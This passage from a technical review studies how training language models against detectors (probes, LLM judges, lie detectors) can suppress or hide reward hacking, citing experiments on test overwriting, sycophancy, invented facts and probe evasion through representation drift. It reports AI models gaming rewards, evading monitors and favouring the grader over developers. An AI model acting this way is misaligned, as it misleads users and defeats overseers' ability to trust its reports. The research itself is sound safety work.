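Under this formula, if the only reward is a penalty c on flagged outputs, the optimum divides their probability by exp(c/β) relative to unflagged outputs, which all scale up by the same factor. As the penalty grows, the result approaches the distribution that rejection sampling gives. So in this idealised case, training against a detector favours hidden failures no more than filtering with it does. Hidden failures gain an advantage over good behaviour when they also earn more of some other reward, as undetected tampering does on a coding problem that no legitimate patch can pass. Real training can also depart from this ideal because an update on one output changes the probabilities of similar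 outputs too.

Training would reach the optimum if it ran long enough, but on-policy training can reinforce a failure only after the model samples it. With 256 answers per step, as in the experiment by Wong and colleagues, a failure with probability 1 in 100,000 would turn up about once in 390 steps. A run might therefore end before the model has produced it more than a few times.

### When filtering becomes training

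The ceiling on best-of-n no longer applies if the developer trains the model on the winners and repeats the process. If training reproduced the distribution of winners perfectly, each round of best-of-16 could multiply a rare output's probability by up to 16. Four rounds could multiply it by up to 16⁴, or 65,536, which raises the ceiling on the hidden failure from 16 in 100,000 to about 66%. An output that always scores highest would actually reach 48%, because four perfect rounds are equivalent to one round of best-of-65,536. A fifth round would bring it above 99.99%.

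Real training won't reproduce the winners perfectly, and rare outputs can drop out by chance. If the developer trained on the winners from 10,000 tasks like this one, the first round would supply only one or two examples of the hidden failure. Beirami and colleagues note that the developers of Llama 2 used this procedure, fine-tuning the base model on best-of-n winners.

With a pass/fail detector, a short derivation shows why filtered fine-tuning resembles reinforcement learning so closely. The average reward is the sum of p(y) × r(y) over all outputs. A small change in p(y) equals p(y) times the change in log p(y), so the gradient of the average reward is

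∇(average reward) = average over the model's outputs of r(y) × ∇log p(y)

Let the reward be 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The failures drop out of the sum, and the average reward is simply the pass rate:

∇P(pass) = P(pass) × average over *passing* outputs of ∇log p(y)

The average on the right is the direction in which fine-tuning on the passing outputs moves the weights. For a single prompt, the first steps of the two methods therefore differ only in size. Their directions diverge as the weights change, because the stored outputs no longer come from the current model, but they match again when a fresh batch is drawn. So a developer who repeatedly samples, filters and fine-tunes is doing reinforcement learning with a reward for passing the detector.

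Over many prompts, the factor P(pass) puts filtering at a disadvantage. Plain reinforcement learning weights each prompt in proportion to its pass rate, while redrawing until every prompt has one passing answer weights all prompts equally. On an impossible coding task, perhaps 1% of patches pass, all by tampering that the detector misses. Redrawing adds one of these patches to the training data for every such task, with about 100 times the relative weight that plain reinforcement learning would give it.

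One advantage of a strict pass/fail filter over best-of-n is that it stops changing the distribution after the first round, as long as the detector always gives the same output the same verdict. A second round then has nothing left to remove, whereas best-of-n can rank the outputs again each round and shift the distribution further.

### Ranking what the filter lets through

Many systems combine rejection with best-of-n. They draw several candidates, discard those that a safety filter flags, and return the one that a *reward model* (a model trained to predict which answers people prefer) scores highest. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, show how this can favour hidden failures without any training. The filter lets a few unsafe answers through, and if these tend to score highly for helpfulness, the ranking selects them.

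Suppose that 1% of a model's answers are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than every safe answer. Best-of-n will select one of these answers whenever the candidates include any, which happens 63% of the time with 100 candidates and 99% of the time with 500. Wachi and colleagues prove more generally that the probability of selecting an unsafe answer approaches 1 as n grows if the highest-scoring answers that pass the filter are disproportionately unsafe. This can happen even if the filter's errors are extremely rare and the reward model is accurate on average.

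In a toy simulation, 39% of candidates were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter correctly blocked the other 60%. The system then returned the passing candidate that the reward model scored highest. Unsafe candidates were worse on average, but the reward model's errors on them were five times as spread out as its errors on safe ones, so a few got very high scores. The system returned an unsafe answer 2.3% of the time with one candidate and 99.96% of the time with 8,192. Choosing at random among the candidates that passed kept the rate near 2.3%, so the increase came entirely from the ranking.

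Wachi and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they tested a real language model. They drew 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 714 prompts from benchmarks of harmful requests. Llama Guard 3 filtered the answers, and a separate classifier decided which were really unsafe. With a reward model called Beaver, the share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 9.1% with one candidate to 13.4% with 256. With another reward model, Skywork, it fell to 6.8%, although the candidates, the filter's verdicts and the safety labels were the same.

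The system can return an unsafe answer either because no safe answer passed the filter or because the unsafe one outscored every safe one. With 256 candidates, the first happened in 1.6% of cases under both reward models, and the second in 11.7% of cases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork. So whether drawing more candidates made the system less safe depended on how the reward model ranked the unsafe answers the filter had missed. Every answer counted here had passed the filter, so the rise under Beaver means there were more hidden failures per answer returned, not only that they made up a larger share of all failures.

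Wachi and colleagues also tried a rule that limits how strongly selection favours the top-scoring answers. It kept the unsafe rate closer to its starting level under Beaver, but under Skywork it did worse than plain best-of-n, with 8.7% unsafe answers. Such a rule reduces the damage from a bad ranking but also loses some of the benefit of a good one.

### How over-optimisation looks when measured

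Selecting on an imperfect score often helps at first and then does harm, an effect called *over-optimisation*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth and called its scores the *gold* reward. They used its preferences to train smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised a language model against a proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold reward.

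Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. With a and b as constants fitted separately for each method, the gold reward R followed two different curves:

best-of-n: R = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (a − b × log d)

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the curve's form using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies trained on more data gave a higher peak. The size of the model being optimised mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

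Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two. When compared by proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak in gold reward. This counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always exploits a flawed score more than selection does. But the study measured average quality, so it would have missed failures too rare to affect the average.

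In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward at any given KL divergence was about the same with a KL penalty as without it, so the penalty worked much like stopping the training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that best-of-n accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose with more candidates and then fell. Accuracy kept rising with a pessimistic correction, which marks down less trustworthy scores.

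Khalaf and colleagues explain the curve's simple shape by proving that, for best-of-n and several related methods, the true reward either moves in one direction as selection gets stronger or changes direction exactly once. A single turning point is easy to search for, and they provide an algorithm that finds it. However, the algorithm needs examples with known true rewards, which a developer doesn't have for a failure that no available detector can identify.

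The most recent of these studies asks how much optimisation a reward model can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the set-up of Gao and colleagues with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons as training data for the proxies. They prove that the true gain can be at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

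where σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of known responses that are relevant to a given prompt. A law of this form, growing with the square root of whichever is smaller, K or log M, explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their measurements. Beyond a K of about log(pM), the proxy has no more information to offer, and further optimisation risks exploiting its errors. The data requirement is steep, because a developer who wants to double the useful K has to roughly square the number of comparisons.

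### When a KL penalty offers no protection

Gao and colleagues also considered what would happen if the proxy score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. A fixed fraction of every gain in the proxy score would then be real:

Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise))

Under this model, the true reward never falls as the proxy score rises. The true reward did fall in their experiments, so the errors must have had a differently shaped distribution or depended on the answers.

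*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies which distributions of reward-model error are dangerous. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The danger depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence and no improvement in true quality.

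A model can raise its average reward by producing extreme outputs slightly more often. If one in 1,000 of its answers is overrated by the reward model by at least 1,000 units, those answers add at least 1 unit to its average reward. With a heavy tail in which the chance of an error above x is 1/x², the original model already produces such outputs once in a million answers, and raising that to once in 1,000 shifts the model by only about 0.006 nats. With a light tail in which the chance is e⁻ˣ, the original probability is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and the same change requires a shift of about 1 nat. If the same gain comes from rarer but more extreme outputs, the shift becomes even smaller under the heavy tail but stays at about 1 nat under the light tail.

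A KL penalty discourages a model from exploiting light-tailed errors in its reward but barely penalises it for exploiting heavy-tailed ones. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then loosening the penalty lets true quality grow without limit. They concede that the errors don't seem to be independent of true quality in practice.

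They also looked at the tails of two open reward models, Starling 7B and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored thousands of random and model-written texts, and ran an automated search for texts with unusually high scores. The results mostly suggested light tails, although Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous. The highest-scoring text from the search was so improbable that making a chat model produce it 1% of the time would shift the model by about 13 nats, yet this would raise its average reward by less than 0.03.

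A bounded reward has no heavy tail. Test-based rewards for coding are usually bounded, because a patch either passes or fails. Even so, the hidden failure in the earlier example took over with a reward advantage of only one unit, because the penalty for moving away from the original model was too small. The KL divergence would reach 11.5 nats in that example, which a developer monitoring it could notice. With heavy-tailed errors, the KL divergence might be small enough to seem safe.

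### How a trait spreads during training

The exponential formula describes where reinforcement learning would end, but developers usually stop before that. Several groups have recently borrowed equations from evolutionary biology to describe the path. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which in its simplest form is

change in the average trait = covariance(fitness, trait) / average fitness

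In reinforcement learning, reward takes the place of fitness. A trait becomes more common if the outputs that show it tend to earn more reward, even if the trait itself contributes nothing to the reward. The study tested this on a toy model with a fixed list of possible actions, where reward depended on quality and a second, irrelevant trait correlated with quality to varying degrees. The trait spread when it correlated positively with reward and declined when it correlated negatively. When no action showed the trait, its frequency could not change. A hidden failure can therefore spread if it occurs more often in outputs that earn reward for other reasons.

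Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It expresses the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common as measurable quantities, so researchers should be able to use measurements to settle some arguments that have so far been qualitative.

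The speed of the spread depends heavily on how common a behaviour is at the start. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt to predict which behaviours would grow during reinforcement learning. Under GRPO, the gain in a behaviour's log-weight per batch of answers is proportional to

share of answers that show the behaviour × their average advantage

where the advantage is how far an answer's reward exceeds the average of its group, after scaling. At equal advantage, a behaviour that appears in 10% of answers therefore gets 10,000 times the push of one that appears in 1 in 100,000. The developers measured how common each behaviour was before reinforcement learning and how much reward it earned, and the two together predicted its later growth better than its initial frequency did alone. The same method accurately predicted how changes to the reward would suppress misbehaviour.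 To use it on a hidden failure, though, a developer would first have to measure how common the failure is.

Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* finds the same rich-get-richer pattern. On this view, the model's behaviour before reinforcement learning largely determines what gets amplified, which helps explain why a failure that could in theory reach 99.98% may never become common.

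*Rate or Fate?* (2026) studies GRPO when the reward comes from a checker that makes mistakes. It finds that training eliminates bad answers if the checker's true positive rate is higher than its false positive rate, and makes bad answers take over if it is lower. If the two rates are equal, the mix of answers stays the same. Among the good answers, the one that was most common at the start eventually replaces the others.

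This gives a simple test, for each kind of failure, of whether training on a detector's verdicts alone would make it more common relative to honest work. Suppose a detector flags 5% of honest patches. If it flags 10% of patches with one kind of tampering, it misses most of them, but training on its verdicts would still slowly make that tampering rarer relative to honest work. If it flags only 2% of patches with another kind, that kind would become more common, because the detector flags honest work more often. False positives can therefore push training towards a hidden failure, as well as waste good outputs. Any additional reward for tampering would strengthen that push.

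These equations track behaviour, but the same behaviour can come from different motives. The behavioural selection model, a framework for predicting what AI systems will come to want, applies the argument to motives: training makes a motive more common if it leads to behaviour that training reinforces. A coding assistant might solve problems honestly because it wants the code to work, because it wants the reward, or because it wants to keep its developers' trust for some later purpose. These motives could all look the same during training, but *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* warns that they could lead to radically different behaviour after release. It also acknowledges that the model leaves out an important factor, how an AI's motives might change when it reflects on them.

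Reward-seeking is a particular concern when training against a detector, because it gives a model a reason to avoid only the failures that its grader will notice. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when reward-seeking should win out over habits that earn reward without aiming for it. More varied training tasks favour reward-seeking in the toy model, since each habit works on only some tasks while reward-seeking works on all. If the tasks are varied enough, even a motive that starts out very rare can come to dominate. Trait Selection Decomposition also predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments.

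Evidence from real models is mixed on whether reinforcement learning makes a model side with its grader over its users or developers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader would reward one behaviour and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. Later versions sided more with the grader. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

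## Experiments that penalise flagged outputs or drop them

Only experiments can show how often training against a real detector produces hidden failures. Wong and colleagues made the most direct comparison of penalties and screening, using the same detectors for both and ten training runs per condition. Most runs with a simple penalty still ended in reward hacking. Screening with a probe prevented one side effect of the penalty but not the hacking, and screening with a judge brought no benefit.

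### Three tasks with a loophole

Many earlier studies had to prompt a model to cheat, or fine-tune it on examples of cheating, before they could study the behaviour. Wong and colleagues built three tasks in which Qwen3-4B starts to cheat during reinforcement learning without any such help:

- In the coding task, an answer earns 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling. The model can collect both by overwriting the tests.
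- In the medical task, advice earns 1 point if it agrees with a physician's answer, and half a point if it is wrong but agrees with a diagnosis that the patient suggested. Half of the suggestions are wrong, and the model learns to go along with them.
- In the biography task, the amount of detail counts twice as much as accuracy or quality of writing. The model learns to invent facts. Without a detector, the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported fell from 23% to 11%, whereas training with equal weights raised it to 49%.

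The runs lasted 400 steps, or 200 for the biographies, and the ten runs in each condition differed mainly in the order of the training data. Wong and colleagues counted a coding run as hacked once answers that exploited the loophole outnumbered correct ones. They counted a run as *degenerated* if the share of correct answers had fallen below half its original level without any open hacking.

Even before training, the detectors missed many hacks and wrongly flagged some other answers. The main probe was fitted to general examples of deception, not to this task. On a set of coding answers, it flagged 51% of the hacks and about 10% of the other answers. The main judge, Qwen3 235B, flagged 67% of the hacks and 3.5% of the rest. Its instructions described how the tests worked but did not mention the loophole.

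### What the penalties taught the model

The standard penalty was 3 points, the same as the reward for a correct solution. With both detectors, the models still hacked in most runs, and they learned little programming. Models trained with the judge ended up slightly better than the original model but far worse than a model trained without the loophole, while those trained with the probe ended up slightly worse than the original.

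A model can get past a probe by writing hacks that the probe would have missed from the start, or by changing its internal activations so that the probe gives the same text a lower score. To tell these apart, Wong and colleagues ran each text through both the trained model and the original model and compared the probe's scores. They call the difference *representation drift*. A negative value means that training lowered the score for the same text.

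In every run with a probe penalty, the model first exploited the probe's existing errors. Drift followed only after hacking had become common, so the hacking did not depend on drift at first. Nanda had earlier suggested that using a probe's score only as a reward is less worrying than letting training calculate how to lower the score. In these runs, the reward alone was enough to produce drift. But the drift was mostly local, which is consistent with Nanda's reply to Schoen. It was strong in the layer that the probe read and weaker in a nearby layer. Probes on one much earlier layer and two later ones showed no negative drift.

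Perhaps the most worrying run is one in which the model never hacked. The probe's threshold was set low, so at the start it wrongly flagged about 60% of the model's answers. By the end it flagged almost none, which would look like a complete success. But when Wong and colleagues tried the probe on stored hacks from other runs, it caught 48% of them, down from 89% before training. False alarms alone had led the model to become harder to read, so any future hacks were more likely to go undetected.

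Better training data for the probe didn't fully solve this. Wong and colleagues trained another probe on actual hacks from three unpenalised runs, then repeated those runs with the new probe as a penalty. No hacking emerged, and the average drift was zero. In seven runs with a different data order, the new probe still suppressed hacking, but drift averaged −0.32, compared with −0.24 for the original probe. It is rarely practical for a developer to do a full training run just to build a probe for an exact repeat of it.

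### Why screening still selects

Screening with the probe eliminated drift. It removed flagged answers before the algorithm calculated the group's average reward, so the model never learned that a flagged answer would have done better with a lower probe score. Hacking still occurred through errors the probe had from the start.

A worked example shows why. Suppose the model writes 16 answers to one problem. Ten are honest but wrong and earn 0.5 each, two are correct and earn 3.5, and four are hacks, which also earn 3.5. The detector flags three of the hacks. Ignoring the rescaling step in GRPO, the algorithm then reinforces or discourages each answer according to its distance from the group average:

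| | Penalty of 3 points | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| Group average | 1.06 | 1.19 |
| Each correct answer | +2.44 | +2.31 |
| The missed hack | +2.44 | +2.31 |
| Each flagged hack | −0.56 | 0 |
| All four hacks together | +0.75 | +2.31 |

When a detector flags three of four similar hacks, both methods reinforce the missed hack as much as a correct solution. Penalising the flagged hacks should also discourage the missed one somewhat, because it resembles them. Screening drops the flagged hacks, so it loses this benefit. But only the penalty directly contrasts hacks that score high on the detector with hacks that score low, and this contrast teaches the model to evade detection.

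Wong and colleagues tried screening with the true labels, which is equivalent to having a perfect detector, and hacking still emerged in four of ten runs. Their definition of a hack was too narrow. It covered only answers that passed solely because they overwrote the tests, so an answer that overwrote the tests but also solved the problem got through screening with full reward. The habit of overwriting tests spread through such answers, and the screened model received no penalty to discourage it.

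### How strong the signal should be

Wong and colleagues next varied how much the detector influenced training. They changed the size of the penalty, its form (fixed or proportional) and the threshold for flagging an output. To put these changes on one scale, they divided the average penalty by the average of the other rewards over the first 20 steps, before hacking emerged.

Fewer runs hacked or degenerated when the signal was stronger (r = −0.65). With the weakest penalties, the model learned to hack without needing to evade the detector, because occasional small penalties didn't outweigh the reward. But among the probe runs, a stronger signal also went with more drift. That correlation was much weaker (r = −0.24, where negative drift means more evasion), so signal strength explains only a small part of the differences in drift between runs.

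The harshest setting combined a proportional penalty with double weight, and 40% of its runs degenerated. In these runs, the model stopped attempting the tasks and produced useless answers that the detector passed. The average penalty at that weight started out close to the reward for a correct solution, so avoiding flags mattered about as much as solving problems. Only 12 of 670 runs degenerated overall, but the degenerate runs against probes had the largest drift, averaging −0.62. Wong and colleagues therefore count degeneration as a way of evading the detector.

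Choosing the threshold involves a similar trade-off. At the strictest threshold, the out-of-domain probe caught only 13% of coding hacks. At the loosest, it caught 88% but also flagged 40% of acceptable answers. Wong and colleagues had chosen that loosest threshold to give a 10% false positive rate on the probe's own validation data, so a false positive rate measured on one kind of text may be a poor guide to the rate on another.

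### Why random errors do less damage

Wong and colleagues also simulated detectors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. The simulated detectors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed hacking and preserved programming ability at least as well as real detectors that were equally or more accurate before training. This is because a model can't learn to trigger random errors. If a detector misses a random tenth of hacks, it still catches every kind of hack nine times out of ten.

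They explain the success of the 90% detector by comparing expected rewards. A hack earns 3.5 points if the detector misses it and 0.5 if the detector flags it:

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest attempt earns 0.5 for compiling and, at the success rate of about 35% that models had reached when hacking usually broke out, another 0.35 × 3 on average. The detector wrongly flags a tenth of these attempts:

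0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Trying honestly therefore pays better. The same calculation for the other detectors, using the rates they showed before training, gives a more complicated picture:

| Detector | Expected reward for hacking | Expected reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.50 | 1.55 |
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Random errors, 70% accurate | 1.40 | 0.65 |
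| Judge | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Out-of-domain probe | 1.97 | 1.26 |

On these figures, hacking and honest work should have earned almost the same reward on average under the judge, and the random 70% detector should have done clearly worse than the judge. The random detector didn't do worse, probably because the judge's figures held only for the hacks in the test set. A kind of hack that the judge always misses would earn the full 3.5 points, while no kind of hack can average more than 1.4 against the random detector. But 1.4 is still over twice the reward for honest work, so the 70% detector's result may be due more to the failure of the real detectors than to its own strength.

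Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, isolated the effect of error structure in a simpler setting by training models to add and subtract decimals with a checker that made errors of a chosen kind. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly changed final accuracy. Systematically rejecting correct answers in a certain format had a similar effect, because the model learned to avoid the format. Systematically passing wrong answers, as a detector with a blind spot would, did lasting damage. In two conditions, the checker passed any answer that contained a particular word. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), reports that final accuracy fell from 85.6% to 64.3% with one word and to 0.6% with the other.

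These outcomes depended on how often the model used the word at first and how much extra reward the word brought. The checker's initial error rate didn't predict them, and training could collapse even when false passes were very rare at the start. A trigger that worked only half the time was not worth exploiting. This suggests that making a detector's verdicts less predictable could protect it, even if they also became somewhat less accurate.

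Random errors are sometimes harmful, though. Gupta and Joshi describe one experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72% on a mathematics benchmark after the experimenters flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, compared with 76% under clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30%, although theory predicts only slower learning at that rate.

### Judges that took no part in training

The earlier arithmetic about held-out tests depended on how far evasion of one detector carries over to another. Wong and colleagues measured this in three of the runs with a judge penalty. The judge used in training lost 43 percentage points of accuracy. Three other judges, which had played no part in the training, lost nearly as much when they graded the same answers:

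| Judge | Loss of accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B (used in training) | 43 points | not given |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34 points | 19 to 50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33 points | 14 to 51 |
| GLM 5.1 | 30 points | 12 to 48 |

The intervals are wide because they come from three runs, and Wong and colleagues note that stronger judges or better instructions might have remained reliable. But the result fits other evidence that judges tend to make the same errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a panel of nine frontier judges gave only about as much information as two independent votes. A developer who trains against one judge and holds out another as a test may therefore learn much less from the held-out judge than its accuracy on ordinary answers suggests.

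More capable judges held up better when Wong and colleagues trained models directly against them. All four judges had performed similarly on the test set before training. After training, models penalised by GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, and those penalised by Qwen3 235B solved 12.7%. Letting the judge reason before it answered helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse. So a developer can't identify the best judge from a static test, or assume that more reasoning will improve a judge.

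### Easier problems and better designs

The expected-reward comparison also implies that hacking should be less attractive when honest work succeeds more often. Against the random 90% detector, an honest attempt earns 0.2 + 3s points on average, where s is the success rate, so it beats hacking only if s is above 20%. The model's starting success rate on the standard problem set was almost exactly 20%.

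Wong and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty by mixing in easier problems, which raised the starting success rate to 38% or 49%. Without any detector, all runs hacked on the hardest set but only 60% did on the easiest. Hacking also started about 70 steps later, and runs that hacked kept slightly more of their programming ability. Extending the easy runs to 800 steps made almost no difference, so the easier problems did more than delay the hacking. Runs with detectors also hacked less often on easier problems.

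Making the intended behaviour easier had a substantial effect without any change to the detector. This supports Nanda's argument that a detector only needs to be harder to defeat than the intended behaviour is to learn. The approach does not help with tasks that have no honest solution.

Wong and colleagues then applied their lessons together in the medical and biography tasks. They set lower thresholds to catch more hacks, used easier training examples, and chose a more capable judge. Where the detector was a probe, they replaced the penalty with screening.

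In the medical task, both improved detectors cut the rate of misleading agreement by 22 or 23 points compared with unmonitored training, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The probe version lowered performance by about one point, and the judge version did not lower it. Each change contributed to the result. The probe achieved its result at a threshold that flagged 75% of hacks and 48% of acceptable answers, so screening can work with a poor detector if the developer can do without half of the good data.

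The biography task was harder. The improved judge eliminated the hacking, which the simple judge had not reduced at all, and removing either the lower threshold or the more capable judge undid much of that gain. But Wikipedia supported only 32% of the claims in the resulting biographies, compared with 49% after training without the loophole. The improved probe lowered the hacking rate by only 9 points. It caught 68% of hacks in its test set but about 30% of those that emerged in training. On this task, the easier examples and the switch to screening slightly increased hacking, so the advice to screen when using probes doesn't hold for every task.

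All these results come from one small model that wrote no reasoning before its answers. A larger model might evade detectors in more sophisticated ways, while written reasoning would give a detector more text to analyse. The researchers also knew each loophole and could label every hack, so they could tell when a detector had failed. Developers usually lack that knowledge for the failures that matter most.

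### Earlier results with penalties and selection

The same three researchers had published a smaller study in December 2025, using only the coding task and three runs per condition. In that study, penalties looked better than screening. No run hacked when a probe set the penalty, but one of three did when the probe screened outputs. Penalties from a judge kept hacking low, but two of three runs hacked when the judge did the screening. Across all the detectors, hacking passed 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. Screening preserved about 2 points more programming ability at equal accuracy.

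The 2025 probe beat a simulated detector with 90% accuracy, the opposite of the later finding. One likely reason is that the 2025 probe had learned from hacks on similar coding problems, which the researchers had held out of the training data, while the main probe in 2026 had learned only from general examples of deception. The earlier runs were also half as long. Screening with true labels left the 2025 models hacking in only 0.9% of answers, but ten longer runs later showed that such screening often fails.

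The 2025 study also showed how heavy screening can backfire. In one run, the probe eventually flagged more than half of the answers. The few hacks it missed then made up a large part of the remaining answers, and each update reinforced them strongly.

An older experiment used a probe penalty without training the model that wrote the answers. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, wanted to reduce *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They trained a probe to recognise it in the activations of a reward model, where it classified 94% of test examples correctly. They then subtracted the probe's score S from the original reward R:

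new reward = R − λ × S

The weight λ was set so that the probe penalty typically varied three quarters as much as the reward. OpenChat-3.5 then commented on 300 poems, and best-of-n sampling chose the highest-scoring of up to 32 comments, using either the original reward from a model called UltraRM or the reward with the probe penalty. GPT-4 measured sycophancy by judging how much more positive the comments were when the user claimed to like a poem than when the user claimed to dislike it. As n increased, this gap grew with the original reward but shrank with the probe penalty.

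GPT-4 in effect served as a held-out test, and it confirmed that the probe had reduced the behaviour and not merely its own score. But the set-up was favourable, because neither the model that wrote the comments nor the separate reward model that the probe read ever changed. Best-of-32 could only exploit errors the probe already had, and could make none of them more than 32 times as likely. The result shows that an imperfect probe can guide selection well, but it provides little evidence about training, where Wong and colleagues found that a similar kind of penalty failed to reduce sycophancy until they redesigned it.

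### A detector with a deliberate blind spot

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) came closer to counting the hidden failures that training adds. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, they trained Qwen3-8B on an arithmetic game with three known ways to cheat. Their detector caught every instance of one kind of cheating and none of the other two. After a first round of fine-tuning, the model cheated in 4.7% of all answers, including 2.0% where it cheated in the way the detector caught.

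Without a detector, reinforcement learning made the model cheat in the visible way most of the time. Penalising flagged outputs eliminated visible cheating, but the model then cheated in one of the hidden ways, which the detector missed, in about 26% of its answers. That kind of cheating had started at 1.6%, so training made it about sixteen times more common and didn't just increase its share of all cheating. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

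Ward and colleagues compared penalties with screening, which drops flagged answers, in six toy tasks using a much smaller model with 135 million parameters. Both methods nearly eliminated visible hacks but left high rates of hidden ones. Screening offers no protection when the detector's blind spot doesn't change and the model can easily find it. However, they deliberately chose tasks in which penalties fail, so the experiment shows that these failures can happen but not how often.

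Accurate labels can change the outcome of penalising hacks. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which introduced the arithmetic game, tested penalties on Qwen2.5-7B based on the true hacking status of each answer. The penalties kept hacking below 20% and preserved performance on the task. Removing all hacking examples from the data before the initial fine-tuning worked even better. Hacking then stayed near zero throughout the later reinforcement learning, which has little hacking to reinforce when a model rarely samples it.

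Ward and colleagues propose an alternative to penalising or dropping flagged answers, for use when the detector has blind spots. They add two sets of new neurons to the model. A flagged answer keeps its full reward but updates only one set, while an unflagged answer updates both. After training, they delete the set that learned from the flagged answers.

This removes the incentive to switch to hidden hacks. During training, the model cheated in the visible way in up to 38% of its answers, and since that already earned full reward, hidden hacks never became common. Deleting the extra neurons cut cheating of all kinds to 1.6%, below the starting rate, and the model kept most of what it had learned about the game. The separation mattered, because when Ward and colleagues let every answer update both sets of neurons and then deleted one set, the model still cheated in about 22% of answers.

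The method often teaches the intended task less well than a penalty does. If the model turns entirely to visible cheating, no honest answers remain for it to learn from. If what the disposable neurons learn from visible hacks has little in common with the hidden hacks, deleting those neurons may not remove the hidden hacks. Ward and colleagues used simple rules as detectors in these experiments. They have yet to test the method during reinforcement learning with judges, whose blind spots are harder to describe.

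## Experiments that use a lie detector to label training data

A lie detector can also influence a model's training without scoring the model's own answers. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a lie detector to help label pairs of answers, then trained language models on the labels. One model lied in 8% of its answers and another in 93%, mainly because the detector used to label the first model's training data caught more lies.

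Cundy and Gleave were studying *preference learning*, in which people choose the better of two answers and the model learns from their choices. People who can't check the facts may prefer a pleasing lie. Experts would catch it, but paying them to read every answer would cost too much. A developer might therefore have experts label a small sample, train a lie detector on that sample, and send the experts only the answers it flags. Cundy and Gleave expect companies to adopt something like this to save money.

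### How the experiment worked

The dataset for these experiments has about 65,000 questions, each with some background facts, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, a finance chief asks an app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened with its recommendations. The assistant's instructions mention a glitch that showed unsuitable content to children. The assistant admits this in the truthful answer and denies it in the deceptive one.

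The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and had four steps:

1. They fitted a probe to the model's activations, using 5% of the examples. At one threshold it caught about 68% of lies and wrongly flagged 0.1% of truthful answers. At a looser one it caught about 91% and wrongly flagged 1%.
2. Simulated labellers compared the two answers to each question in another 90% of the examples. An undetected lie was worth 2 points to them, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1.
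3. The model trained briefly on the answers the labellers had chosen, and then learned from their preferences by one of two methods.
4. GPT-4o judged whether the finished model's answers to the remaining questions were lies. It agreed with human judgements 91% of the time.

The labellers' choices were partly random. With R for an answer's points, the chance that they preferred the lie was

P(lie chosen) = exp(R of lie) / (exp(R of lie) + exp(R of truth))

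This is 73% for an undetected lie and 12% for a detected one.

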